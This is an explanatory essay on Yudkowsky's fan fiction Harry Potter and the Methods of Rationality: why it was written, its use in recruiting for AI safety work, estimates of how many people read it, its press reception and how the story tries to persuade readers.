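# Rationalist web fiction and fan fiction as a way into AI safety

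## What is Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and why was it written?

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is fan fiction by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Fan fiction borrows the characters and setting of another author's work, in this case J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter novels. Yudkowsky published the story free online, one or a few chapters at a time, between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015. It has 122 chapters and about 660,000 words. In this version, Harry applies the scientific method to magic.

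Then as now, Yudkowsky worked mainly on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. He is most concerned with alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, which in 2010 he called "Friendly AI". He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Between 2006 and 2009 he also wrote several hundred blog essays on reasoning, science and AI, known as the Sequences. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a community blog and forum, for essays of this kind. The people and groups that grew up around it make up the rationalist community. They use "rationality" to mean forming true beliefs and acting to achieve one's goals, and much of their writing is about the mistakes that keep people from doing either.

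Two groups close to the rationalist community matter to the story's history. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It overlaps with the rationalist community and funds much AI safety work. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques in workshops. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, it grew out of Yudkowsky's experience that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it. In 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to look for a solution. The same year the Singularity Institute (2011) ran a one-week "minicamp" and a ten-week "boot camp" on rationality. Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch then founded CFAR in 2012, and by June 2022 it had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder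 close to effective altruism, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR (2025) reports that it held about 60 four-and-a-half-day workshops up to early 2020 and began holding them again in 2025.

### The plot

In Rowling's novels, Harry is an orphan whose aunt and uncle mistreat him until, at eleven, he learns that he is a wizard and leaves for a boarding school, Hogwarts. Other wizards already know his name because the dark wizard Voldemort killed his parents and somehow failed to kill him. In HPMOR, his aunt has married an Oxford professor, and they have raised Harry kindly, at home, on science and science fiction. When Professor McGonagall of Hogwarts turns into a cat in front of him, Harry objects that she has violated the conservation of energy and demands to know how she can still think with a cat-sized brain.

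The story covers only Harry's first year at the school. He makes friends with Hermione Granger, who beats him in almost every class, and with Draco Malfoy, whose father has taught him to despise wizards from non-magical families. Harry runs experiments on spells with both of them. The results make Draco doubt his prejudice, and Harry discovers how to transform part of an object without transforming the whole, which becomes crucial to the ending. His mentor is Professor Quirrell, the clever and cynical teacher of defence against dark magic, who organises the pupils into armies that fight mock battles.

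After the winter holidays the story grows darker. Harry faces a Dementor, one of the creatures that guard the wizards' prison, Azkaban. He recognises it as a shadow of death and destroys it with a new version of the charm that wizards use to repel them. Quirrell persuades him to help a prisoner escape from Azkaban. Hermione founds a society to fight bullies and to protest against the expectation that heroes be male. The authorities then try her on a false charge of attempting to murder Draco, and Harry gives up his fortune to keep her out of prison. Soon afterwards a troll kills her. Harry hides her body and vows to bring her back to life.

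Quirrell is Voldemort, and he arranged both the charge and the killing. He makes Harry help him steal the Philosopher's Stone, which can make magical transformations permanent, and they use it to revive Hermione. But Voldemort knows of prophecies that Harry will endanger the world. He compels Harry to swear a magically binding vow never to risk destroying it, then orders his followers to shoot him. Harry quickly works out how to use partial transformation to kill the followers and disable Voldemort, then erases Voldemort's memory. At the end, Harry plans to close Azkaban and use the Stone to restore people's health and youth.

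Yudkowsky drew this Harry partly from himself. In Gretta's interview *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore* (2025), he described the character as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off". He also said he had expected readers to see at once that Quirrell was Voldemort, as the equivalent teacher is in Rowling's first book, but many did not.

### Publication

The chapters first appeared on FanFiction.Net, a large archive of amateur stories. Yudkowsky used the pen name "Less Wrong", as LessWrong's *Methods of Rationality (Fanfiction)* records, so the byline advertised his forum. The story soon drew attention outside the forum, and on 6 April 2010, just over five weeks after the first chapter, a user of the link-sharing site MetaFilter posted the cat scene for discussion.

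According to Yudkowsky's *Author's Note 119* (2015), he wrote 365,000 words in the first nine months, which is more than half of the finished text in less than a sixth of the time. He slowed down badly after chapter 63. He blamed the habit of reading reviews, the strain of promising chapters by a set date, and the number of plot threads he had to tie up. The serial had reached chapter 77 by September 2011 and chapter 101 by December 2013. From February 2012 the story also had its own site, hpmor.com, where Yudkowsky posted chapter notes and monthly progress reports.

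### What Yudkowsky said about his reasons

Journalists and bloggers often say that HPMOR was meant for recruitment from the start. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic* (November 2023) states, without a source, that Yudkowsky wrote it "explicitly as a recruiting tool". The article is about Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days and whose name Yudkowsky had given to a minor character. It also wrongly calls Yudkowsky the founder of CFAR, and its writer had not read the story. The claim may still be true, but it has to be checked against what Yudkowsky himself wrote, taking into account the date of each statement.

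In a 2010 author's note, from the first months of the serial, Yudkowsky told readers that he had started the story partly because he had got stuck on a book, and that his top priority was therefore to have fun writing again. The book was a nonfiction guide to rationality, meant to condense the Sequences for a wider public. He found it so hard to write that he asked acquaintances to sit with him while he worked on it.

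A second piece of evidence from 2010 comes from the LessWrong discussion thread *harry potter and the methods of rationality*. Someone had mentioned Friendly AI in a post about the story, and a commenter removed the mention. The commenter was evidently Yudkowsky, since he refers to "my readers". He explained that he felt "fairly strongly about not mixing that into the fic", and added that people who could not stop talking about Friendly AI while discussing Harry Potter might have a problem. This makes it unlikely that he planned to preach AI risk openly through the story. He could still have had an indirect plan, and some fan fiction readers suspected one. A critic quoted in the same thread called the story "a thinly veiled commercial for the author's blog/institute".

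The critic had a point about the blog, at least. Yudkowsky was open about wanting readers to go on to his essays. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an article on the fan-works wiki Fanlore, includes an appeal in which he asked readers to recommend the story widely and then go on to LessWrong and the Sequences. He called the story "but a shadow" of the Sequences and told readers to begin with a set of essays on how to change one's mind.

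Yudkowsky explicitly linked the story to recruitment for AI research in a note of 10 March 2015, four days before the last chapter. Complaining that his plans were hard to explain briefly, he gave the example of why a Harry Potter fan fiction would be "a good way to recruit International Mathematical Olympiadists" (contestants in the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school pupils) to work on alignment. He made the remark in parentheses, after five years of success, and did not say when he had the idea, though it reads as if he had intended this all along.

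Yudkowsky's *Hero Licensing* (2017) contains his longest account of why he wrote the story. It is an invented conversation, most of which he wrote in 2014, between himself in 2010, a sceptic named Pat, and a masked stranger who is himself in 2014. The younger Yudkowsky says he is writing in his off hours to find out whether he has become slow in general or only on the nonfiction book. He also dislikes how novelists portray intelligent people and wants to see it done right once. And he fears that two years of blogging have not passed on enough real skill, because nonfiction conveys facts, while "fiction writing conveys experiences". When Pat sums up the plan as readers absorbing the experience of being rational, which will somehow help to save the world, the younger Yudkowsky answers "more or less".

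Two remarks by the masked stranger give conflicting evidence of Yudkowsky's aims. He teases his younger self for being careful not to say what he really hopes the story will do, which suggests a larger ambition than any in the 2010 notes. But when Pat asks how many people will read the story and how much one character can affect an average reader, the stranger confirms that he had not thought of these questions at the time, though someone designing a recruiting tool presumably would have. Both remarks deserve some caution, because *Hero Licensing* is also a defence of Yudkowsky's own judgement, written when he knew how well the story had done.

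The evidence supports a weaker claim than 404 Media's. Yudkowsky began HPMOR for pleasure and as a break from another book. He also hoped to teach people to reason, and openly wanted to send them to LessWrong. We can't tell from what he published in 2010 whether he privately hoped to recruit people to AI research as well. Teaching reasoning and recruiting for AI research were closely related aims, though, because he and Salamon thought that people dismissed AI risk because they reasoned badly about it. On that view, a lesson in reasoning is a first step towards AI safety, even if it never mentions AI.

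Later accounts often leave out these complications. About fifteen years after the first chapter appeared, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger in the community, wrote that Yudkowsky had decided a Harry Potter story was the best way to do something about AI safety. Alexander admitted that he and many others had initially doubted this was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, but he thought events had proved them thoroughly wrong.

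### The notes and links around the text

Whatever Yudkowsky intended in 2010, he was soon using the story's audience to support his other work, mostly outside the chapters. The preface on FanFiction.Net directed readers to hpmor.com for attractions including fan art, a podcast, a guide to learning "everything the main character knows", and open jobs "at a related nonprofit". The site's main menu had an entry for CFAR beside the table of contents and the fan art.

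The first large appeal came in the summer of 2011, when the Singularity Institute was seeking $125,000 in donations, which a grant would double, and had raised only $39,000. Yudkowsky announced that he would publish a finished chapter every six days, or every five days if the campaign reached $50,000, every four at $75,000, and every three if it met its goal. According to Fanlore, he offered someone considering a $10,000 gift public credit with "my thousands of fanatic readers" for bringing the next threshold closer. Some fans thought this was an abuse of Rowling's characters. Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no rule against it and promised to withdraw the offer if Rowling or the archive objected.

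By 2013 Yudkowsky was looking for particular kinds of people. In HPMOR's *Author's Notes Ch. 94* (2013), he reported that volunteers were sending free paperbacks of chapters 1 to 17 to talented young people in science and mathematics. He mentioned Stuyvesant High School (a selective public school in New York), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Facebook's offices as destinations. He also asked for testimonials from academics, senior managers and mathematical olympiad contestants, and advertised CFAR's next workshops and its newsletter. By then he was no longer writing the story only in his spare time. In June and again in December of that year, he told readers that his employer had given him working time to write the next chapters.

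In a December 2013 note, which the site archives with HPMOR's *Progress Report, Mar 2014* (2014), Yudkowsky asked readers to donate to MIRI and CFAR. The investor Peter Thiel had promised MIRI $250,000 in matching funds, and would match gifts three times over from people who had never given MIRI more than $5,000 and now did so. Yudkowsky calculated that a new donor who gave $2,500, and whose employer added the same amount, would bring MIRI $20,000. He also passed on CFAR's advertisement for a director of operations. To be a "PC" (a player character in a role-playing game), he wrote, "you've got to involve yourself in the Plot", and seen from a hundred million years in the future, the plot was likely to be the creation of AI or the next great advance in human rationality. He added that important things get done by "whoever actually shows up".

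The last of these appeals came in the note of 10 March 2015, while readers were waiting for the ending. MIRI wanted at least one new executive who could start and run complicated projects unsupervised. It was also "very much looking for competent mathematicians" to work on alignment, especially because Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to research grants in the field. Yudkowsky also wrote in the note that his fiction attracted hostility as well as admirers, and that some of the hostility fell on the projects people associated with him.

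### From the story to AI safety work

These appeals are based on an idea of how a reader might become a researcher. Someone enjoys the story, follows a link to LessWrong, and reads the Sequences, which discuss AI at length. They come to believe that advanced AI could be dangerous, meet others who think so at a CFAR workshop or a local gathering, and eventually donate or take a job at a place like MIRI. The boldest assumption is that people who learn to reason in Yudkowsky's way will also agree with him about AI. The economist James D. Miller, an acquaintance and donor, called that assumption "profoundly arrogant" in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, though he thought it correct and praised HPMOR as an excellent marketing strategy.

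At least one reader seems to have gone most of the way from the story to AI safety. In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky credits it with inspiring an olympiad gold medallist to come to several of MIRI's mathematics workshops. In other cases, it is easy to get the order of events wrong. In October 2010 a reader blogged about the first ten chapters in a post also titled *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2010). He was greatly enjoying them and recognised them as a way to present the author's ideas, but the story had brought him back to a writer he already knew. He had read and liked Yudkowsky's introduction to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and had given up on the other essays only because they did not entertain him enough.

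CFAR is a similar case on a larger scale. Its *Applied Rationality Workshops* says the organisation came into being because some of its staff were "extreme fans" of the Sequences and of HPMOR. Salamon, however, had joined MIRI two years before the first chapter appeared, so the story cannot have brought her into AI safety, though it may later have affected her enthusiasm or her colleagues'. Even when readers did find HPMOR first, it may have made little difference to what they went on to do, because a teenager who is good at mathematics and happily reads 660,000 words about reasoning might have found LessWrong anyway.

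## How many people have read it?

A reasonable guess is that a few hundred thousand people have read a good part of HPMOR, but the evidence is so indirect that it is hard to rule out either 70,000 or 1.5 million. FanFiction.Net does not publish how many people open a story. It shows only the reviews, favourites and follows that some readers leave.

### Reviews, favourites and follows

A review on FanFiction.Net is a comment of any length on a chapter. At chapter 18, two months into the serial, Yudkowsky thanked readers for more than 3,000 reviews and added that *My Immortal*, a notoriously bad Harry Potter story, still had over 11,000. By early 2017, almost two years after the last chapter, HPMOR had nearly 33,000, according to Fanlore. This total is for comments, not people, and one person could leave up to 122 while keeping to the preface's request for at most one per chapter. Reviewers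 also did not need an account, so an unknown number of people appear as "Guest".

Users with an account can also "favourite" a story, which adds it to a public list of ones they like, or "follow" it to hear about new chapters. In 2012 HPMOR had about 9,600 favourites and 8,600 follows, and people had reviewed it under 6,838 different names. Favourites are a fair measure of success, and *Harry Potter and the Engaged Reader* (2020), a study of 16,454 long Harry Potter stories on the site, used them that way. But they undercount readers, because they leave out people who had no account or disliked the story.

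The smaller number of follows is odd, since a reader might want to hear about new chapters without publicly endorsing the story. There may have been fewer follows partly because the site's follow function was clumsy at the time. But hpmor.com also offered its own email alerts, and readers who used those didn't need to follow the story on FanFiction.Net. If that is the main explanation, FanFiction.Net's figures were already missing many of the keenest readers by 2012.

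### Branwen's analysis of the reviews

The most careful work on these numbers is Gwern Branwen's *HP: Methods of Rationality Review Statistics* (2012). Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who often runs such statistical projects, began it during what was then the longest gap between chapters, because he wondered whether the readership was still growing. He wrote a program to download the reviews from FanFiction.Net, extracted the name, chapter and date of each one, and analysed them in the statistics language R.

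Comparing the total reviews for each chapter would have been misleading. Readers tend to stop and comment at the newest chapter because they have nothing more to read, so a chapter that stays newest for months collects far more reviews than one that Yudkowsky followed up within days. Branwen saw this "dead-end" effect in his graphs, so he also worked with a filtered set that kept only the reviews from each chapter's first seven days.

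A straight line did not fit either the filtered reviews or the full set well, so Branwen switched to a quadratic curve and used it to predict how many reviews future chapters would get. Chapters 40 to 70 or so had drawn fewer reviews each than the others. One LessWrong user suggested that this was because Yudkowsky had published them faster, leaving readers less time to comment on each chapter before the next. Branwen was not convinced that the dead-end effect could distort a whole stretch of the story, since nearly everyone who caught up somewhere in those chapters would also have left their dead-end review there. Those chapters might have had fewer readers, or their readers might just have been less likely to leave reviews.

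Branwen also compared HPMOR with a rival story, *Unexpected Circumstances*, to predict when the two would have the same number of reviews. Logarithmic curves, which flatten over time, did not work. Straight lines fitted to the last 100 days of each story's reviews did much better, and predicted that the totals would match in less than five years. A straight line fits a running total only when reviews arrive at a steady rate, so people were apparently still finding HPMOR, or at least commenting on it, while Yudkowsky was publishing nothing. Google searches for the story also mostly held steady after peaking in July 2011, the month of the last Harry Potter film.

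Branwen later added a less encouraging result, using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics. He counted reviewers as "dead" after their last review and found that mortality seemed to be higher in the later chapters. Reviewers who stop posting may still be reading, but the long gaps did weaken at least one reader's attention. *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2015) is by a blogger who otherwise despises fan fiction. The blogger had started the story more than three years earlier, could hardly remember most of it by the end, and thought it would have worked better over a short period.

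Yudkowsky could also have inflated the count by asking for reviews. In the chapter 18 note, he joked that reviews begging him for an update "totally" worked on him. This had no visible effect on the seven-day counts Branwen checked, which were 199 reviews for chapter 17, 199 for chapter 18, 159 for chapter 19, 209 for chapter 20 and 133 for chapter 21.

### From reviews to readers

Branwen's data are good for tracking interest over time, but they can't show how many silent readers there were for each person who wrote a review. Any estimate of the total has to assume that number. The calculation itself is simple:

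readers = total reviews ÷ (reviews per reviewer × share of readers who ever review)

If the average reviewer left three of the 33,000 reviews of early 2017, and one reader in twenty ever left a review, there were 11,000 reviewers and 220,000 readers.

Both assumptions are guesses, though the first can't be very far off. Since 6,838 names had already left reviews by 2012, the average in 2017 can't have been more than about 4.8 per reviewer. The second is much less certain. A common rule of thumb for websites is that 1% of visitors take an active part, but for a story with very engaged readers the share could be 10%. The number of readers changes as follows:

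| Share of readers who review | 2 reviews each | 3 reviews each | 4.8 reviews each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,650,000 | 1,100,000 | 690,000 |
| 5% | 330,000 | 220,000 | 140,000 |
| 10% | 165,000 | 110,000 | 69,000 |

The top row is probably too high. In 2012 HPMOR had about seven reviewers for every ten people who had favourited it, which is a lot because a favourite takes one click and a review takes at least a sentence. Walls-Thumma, in *Why People Don't Comment*, a study of Tolkien fan fiction, found that pleading with readers does little and that they comment when they feel confident and connected to others. HPMOR's fans were well connected, since they tried to solve its mysteries together on LessWrong, in discussion threads that they replaced whenever one approached 500 comments. But people who read the story on hpmor.com or as an e-book, or listened to it, had less occasion to review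 it on FanFiction.Net, which pushes the share of readers who left a review back down.

Another approach gives much larger numbers. Archive of Our Own, a newer fan fiction site, does publish how often people open each story. One LessWrong user took a ratio of about a thousand hits per comment there and assumed that 5 to 10% of hits on a long work come from distinct readers. For 33,000 reviews, that gives 1.65 to 3.3 million readers. But readers on Archive of Our Own can press a "kudos" button instead of writing anything, so a comment there may well represent more people than a review on FanFiction.Net. Hits also include everyone who looked at the first page and left.

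The best-known figure comes from Scott Alexander's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Astral Codex Ten, 11 September 2025), which said that "hundreds of thousands of people" had read HPMOR. Alexander gave no source, but his figure matches the middle of the table. It is more doubtful if "read" means finishing all 660,000 words. Yudkowsky's preface advised people who still disliked the story after chapter 10 to give up, and some of them had presumably left a review by then. The LessWrong census asks respondents whether they finished, but they are not typical readers.

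### Listeners and translations

These estimates leave out many people who encountered the story in another form. According to Fanlore, Eneasz Brodski began a weekly podcast of it in 2011 and completed it on 29 August 2016, with 110 voice actors. The podcast was a finalist for the Parsec Awards, which honour speculative fiction podcasts, in 2012 and 2015. This indicates quality or loyal fans, but not how many people listened. Download figures would help, though they would count many readers again, since a fan could read the early chapters and then listen to them.

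Volunteers have translated at least parts of HPMOR into fifteen languages, though that number mostly reflects how many fans were willing to translate. Only the Russian edition has a firm count of committed supporters, the more than 7,000 people who backed a 2018 campaign to print it.

Visit counts for hpmor.com would be more useful than any of these, since many readers went there directly, but neither Yudkowsky nor the site's maintainers seem to have published them. The site did have regular readers. When the maintainers moved it to a new server, users in the LessWrong thread *why did you trash the old hpmor com* reported a broken chapter menu and complained about the redesign.

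### What the press made of it

HPMOR received an unusual amount of press for a piece of fan fiction. In 2011 Daniel Snyder reported in The Atlantic that it had caused "uproar" among fan fiction readers, who both condemned and praised it. He quoted the science fiction novelist David Brin, who called it "subtle and dramatic and stimulating". In February 2012 a reviewer for The Daily Star, a Bangladeshi newspaper, read the 77 chapters then available in about eleven days. The reviewer wrote that the story had changed their outlook on the world, but that it lacked the polish of a published book and needed an editor to trim it. The legal scholar William Baude, writing for The Washington Post in 2014, called it the best Harry Potter book ever written.

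Alexander's review mentions "lavish positive reviews in Syfy, Vice, and The Atlantic", which slightly overstates their praise. Snyder's article in The Atlantic was as much about a quarrel as about the story's success. In Vice, David Whelan called the story "brilliantly written" in March 2015, but he also wondered whether it was a vehicle for a belief system. Vice asked in a headline whether the story's author was "Spearheading the New Dianetics", a reference to the self-help system from which Scientology grew. Syfy's 2017 article was the most straightforwardly favourable of the three.

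Later journalists have more often mentioned the story as an odd fact about Yudkowsky. In 2023, Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch found it both "admittedly entertaining" and "really tedious". The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of his 2025 book on AI, introduces the fan fiction with "yes, really" and immediately mentions its most notorious admirers. Articles like these have probably told many people that HPMOR exists without giving them much reason to read it.

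### Parties and a future chief executive

Fans also arranged more than 20 "wrap parties" on four continents for the final chapter in March 2015, and the coordinator reported putting hundreds of people in touch with one another. The parties were partly a way to keep the community going, and the coordinator urged hosts to "use the momentum" the story had created. Fans organised another round in March 2025 for the tenth anniversary of the ending. Neither round helps much in estimating the readership, since few readers of any book would attend such a party, but both show how strongly some people felt about this one.

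Emmett Shear, who later served briefly as OpenAI's interim chief executive, read HPMOR as the chapters came out and read the whole story again in 2022. He appears near the end as the new Seeker of the Gryffindor team in Quidditch, a sport played on broomsticks, and falls off a "possibly malfunctioning" one during his second game. Yudkowsky offered cameos to people who drew fan art, and they could pass them on to someone else. Shear described his as a "birthday gift", according to 404 Media, so an artist had probably passed it on to him.

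Shear also accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument about AI and put the chance of catastrophe between 5 and 50%, though that doesn't mean the story convinced him. His case does show that HPMOR's readers included people who later became important in the AI industry, which can't be learned from a count of reviews.

### New readers in 2025 and 2026

People are still starting the story, though it is hard to tell how many. In February 2026, the book site Goodreads listed 94 people as currently reading the first volume, *Harry James Potter-Evans-Verres and the Methods of Rationality*, and 1,026 as wanting to read it. The 94 may include some who gave up years ago and never changed their status. Most new readers probably never record the book there, since the full text is free online. Yudkowsky's Goodreads followers rose from 1,968 to 2,033 between February and August 2026, but his 2025 book on AI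 could easily account for the increase.

Recent writing about HPMOR suggests continuing interest more than new readers. Gretta's July 2025 interview with Yudkowsky scored 435 on LessWrong, but it is full of spoilers and opens with an instruction to read the story first. Branwen's *‘HP:MoR surveys’ directory* includes a 2026 essay in which a writer named Friedman calls the story "a Disney Movie About a Serial Killer".

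Alexander's anecdotes are better evidence that HPMOR has kept gaining new readers. He wrote in 2025 that he still meets "bright young MIT students" who privately credit the story with their interest in AI safety. A student who was 20 that year was about ten when Yudkowsky posted the last chapter, and so most likely read it after it was finished.

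## How does the story try to persuade its readers?

Yudkowsky makes most of his case through Harry, a boy readers are likely to admire, in a world they already know from Rowling. He seldom addresses readers in his own voice inside the chapters. He often gives them a chance to solve a problem before Harry does, and he tends to save the big moral speeches for scenes whose outcome they already care about.

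### A clever boy in a badly run world

In chapter 1, Harry's adoptive parents are quarrelling about whether magic exists. Harry suggests that they stop arguing and run an experiment. Someone from Hogwarts can come to the house and try to do magic, and whichever parent was wrong can admit it. Readers who have sat through a pointless family argument can enjoy siding with the one person who has a sensible idea. Much later, in chapter 104, Harry has to work out who his enemy is with bodies lying around him and almost no time. Yudkowsky writes out the rules of thumb as they pass through Harry's mind, including "what do I notice I am confused by". Readers see what it might feel like to use a technique under pressure, which is the "experience" that Yudkowsky thought nonfiction could not convey.

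Harry's serious mistakes probably make the story more persuasive. Yudkowsky told Gretta that one good source of flaws is a mistake the author once made, for reasons that still seem forgivable. He advised against giving a strong character an arbitrary weakness, and preferred to strengthen everyone else. Dumbledore, the headmaster, therefore has access to all the prophecies, and Quirrell is an older, wiser and more evil version of Harry. Several characters think of themselves as the "Only Sane Person" at Hogwarts, "with considerable justification" according to Yudkowsky. A bright teenager who feels the same way at school will find this flattering. Critics later objected to this attitude, among others.

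The story sets Harry's good sense against a foolish wizarding world. In chapter 4 he visits the wizards' bank and learns that a gold coin is worth seventeen silver ones. Outside the wizarding world, gold is worth far more silver than that. A wizard could therefore exchange silver for gold at the bank, sell the gold elsewhere for more silver, and repeat the process. Yudkowsky named the chapter "The Efficient Market Hypothesis", after the economic theory that easy profits of this kind should not exist because somebody would already have taken them. In chapter 116 he makes a similar joke about Quidditch. Every serious fan knows that improved broomsticks have made matches too short, but the international committee in charge can't agree on a remedy. The Belgians want two-hour matches, as there were when Belgium dominated the sport, while the Italians want to go back to matches that last a week.

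Most readers of Rowling accepted the coins and the rules of Quidditch as children. If they now feel a little foolish, they may wonder what else they have accepted without thinking, perhaps in the real world too. This is a clever use of fan fiction, because a new setting would need long explanation before its flaws could surprise anyone. But Rowling's setting also makes the lesson too easy. As Yudkowsky said in the same interview, the only ultimate truth about this magic is that Rowling made it up for a children's book. Real currencies and committees are often odd for reasons an outsider can't see, and a clever eleven-year-old would have much less success reforming them.

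### Opponents with good arguments

In his essay *How to Write Deep Characters*, Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card's view that propaganda only works when readers feel that the author has been "absolutely fair" to the other side. He adds that a good way to achieve this is to write about a moral question the author hasn't yet settled.

Draco is the best example of such fairness. Yudkowsky wrote him as a good son who wants to live up to his father's morals and doesn't know he is supposed to be the villain. In chapters 22 and 23, Harry gets him to help test whether wizards are losing their power because they marry outsiders. The evidence contradicts what Draco's father taught him, and Draco is so distressed that he uses a torture spell on Harry. Readers who already reject his prejudice can still see how hard it is for him to give it up. They also see someone change his mind because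 of evidence, which is the habit Yudkowsky most wanted to teach.

The story also gives Quirrell a fair hearing. He argues in chapter 34 that wizarding Britain needs to unite behind a strong leader, and he and Harry keep returning to the merits of democracy for much of the book. Because Quirrell is usually the cleverest person in the room, readers can't dismiss his opinions just because they are unpleasant. The risk for an author with a message is that some readers may find the villain more convincing than the hero.

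### Puzzles that readers can solve first

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, describes rationalist fiction as stories in which characters solve problems by thinking and an attentive reader could have found the answer first. Detective stories, by contrast, often end with a genius explaining clues that the reader never had a fair chance to understand. The site refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, a series of Tumblr posts. katydee (2014), in *[LINK] Yudkowsky's Abridged Guide to Intelligent Characters*, shared the series on LessWrong on 30 December 2014, soon after he finished it.

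The guide ranks intelligent characters by level. At the first level, a character has enough sense to resist a stupid plot. Yudkowsky told Gretta this happened while he was writing the escape from Azkaban. He had planned for Harry to ride out on a rocket with no other help, but realised that Harry would die, that readers wouldn't believe he had survived, and that Harry would never have tried it. At the second level, a character solves a problem by combining known facts in a new way, and readers can try to do the same.

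Yudkowsky sometimes misjudged the difficulty. In chapter 25, Harry considers whether the ancient people of Atlantis built the source of magic and told it to respond to phrases such as "Wingardium Leviosa". He then slumps over the breakfast table. Readers were supposed to realise that he had found a contradiction. The phrase is mangled Latin, at most several hundred years old, so nobody in Atlantis could have chosen it. Gretta and many others missed this, and Yudkowsky now wishes he had added the word "Contradiction".

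Readers also found clues that Yudkowsky hadn't planted. Harry feels a sense of doom near Quirrell, and in nearby chapters he thinks about how time-reversed matter would explode on touching ordinary matter. Some readers concluded that Quirrell was Harry, returned from the future. Yudkowsky admitted to Gretta that the theory made sense, and said he would have removed the clue if he had noticed it. The mistake shows how closely people were reading. Readers who defended theories about Quirrell were also practising, well or badly, the kind of reasoning that Yudkowsky wanted to teach.

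### The final exam

Yudkowsky set the largest puzzle at the end of chapter 113, on 28 February 2015, five years to the day after the first chapter. Harry is naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 of his followers, the Death Eaters. The Death Eaters will fire if Harry raises the wand or speaks any language except Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. Yudkowsky told his readers that this was their "final exam" and that they had 60 hours.

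Readers had to find a way for Harry to avoid immediate death. If anyone posted a workable solution by 12:01 a.m. Pacific time on 3 March, the story would continue to chapter 121. Otherwise, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending". Nobody could rescue Harry, he could not acquire new powers, and no argument could turn Voldemort into a good person. Within those limits, Harry could think of any plan that a reader could explain in exact detail. Yudkowsky asked each reader to submit one solution as a review on FanFiction.Net and, preferably, to work alone.

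So many people answered that Yudkowsky posted on Reddit under the title "Help! My evil plan has worked all too well!" Fans sorted the submissions in a spreadsheet, and readers left 508 comments in the LessWrong thread for the chapter. Some wanted Harry to talk his way out, for instance by warning Voldemort that killing Harry might cause the disaster Voldemort feared. Others relied on physics, such as one reader who argued that Harry didn't need to make a gun if he could create a bullet that was already moving. Another reader jokingly proposed using the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, to divide Harry into two identical copies so one could escape.

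In chapter 114, Harry keeps Voldemort talking while transforming a tiny part of his wand into a thread of spider silk. He can make ten centimetres of thread from a cubic millimetre of wand. He loops the thread around the Death Eaters' necks and turns it into carbon nanotubes, which are stronger and sharper than steel wire. He then sends out two more threads, already made of nanotubes, to loop around Voldemort's wrists, and shrinks the centre of the pattern to pull the loops tight. At least one early entry in the fans' spreadsheet had also suggested a thin line through the air.

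One reader in a LessWrong discussion of the solution thought the exam was unfair because Yudkowsky had never clearly established that Harry could do such magic in those conditions. Yudkowsky's warnings about the limits of magic had also seemed like a hint not to look for a spell. According to a partial transcript of a 2020 podcast, posted in the comments on Gretta's interview, Yudkowsky himself thought the climax was probably the story's largest literary flaw. He thought it was only a second-level puzzle, without the depth of the rest of the book, but he had been foreshadowing that exact solution since the first sentence and could no longer change it.

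Even so, the exam may have influenced readers more than any chapter did. For 60 hours, they had to do Harry's thinking themselves rather than just admire it. People also tend to value something more when they have worked hard for it, which psychologists call "effort justification". And the threatened ending gave readers a small share of responsibility for whether Harry lived. Yudkowsky evidently worried that some would take this too seriously. He told anyone with real exams to stay out of it, since one person's absence would hardly affect the chances of success.

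Nobody seems to have measured whether the participants changed more than other readers did. The two groups would be hard to compare, since people who spent a weekend trying to save a fictional character were probably among the most devoted readers already.

### Heroic responsibility

The exam put readers in a position that Harry had described much earlier. In chapter 75, he and Hermione discuss a problem at school, and she says the responsible thing would have been to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry disagrees. His own standard, which he calls "heroic responsibility", means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". He doesn't accept following the rules, trying your best or someone else being in charge as an excuse. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any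 of it on to others.

Telling a teacher can still be a good first step, but Harry objects to thinking that one's job ends there. "Fault" also doesn't have to mean blame. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes a Reddit user's explanation that responsibility, in this sense, refers to "what you are willing to do about it" rather than to a fact about what happened. According to the notes, Yudkowsky endorsed the replies in that thread, so this is probably close to what he meant. Harry gives a similar explanation in chapter 90, after Hermione's death. When McGonagall tries to take the blame, he answers that it is pointless, when analysing a failure, to assign fault to parts of the system that you can't change.

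Harry's idea of responsibility is useful when everyone assumes that someone else is handling a problem. It is also very demanding, because Harry sets no limit on how many problems a person should take on or how much they should sacrifice to solve them. A hero who has misunderstood the problem would also feel obliged to keep going. In chapter 75, Hermione holds the more ordinary view, but Yudkowsky gives Harry the memorable lines.

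### Death and the end of the world

Someone who accepts heroic responsibility still has to choose a problem to work on, and the first one Harry chooses is death. In chapter 39 he argues about it with Dumbledore, who thinks that accepting death is part of wisdom. Harry says that he wants to live one more day and that tomorrow he will still want the same, so he wants to live forever, "proof by induction on the positive integers". He is joking about a method of mathematical proof, and the argument works only if he never tires of life, which Dumbledore disputes. Harry's better argument is that if everyone got hit on the head with a truncheon once a month and nobody could stop it, philosophers would soon find all sorts of benefits in it, but nobody who had escaped the beatings would ask to start them for the sake of those benefits.

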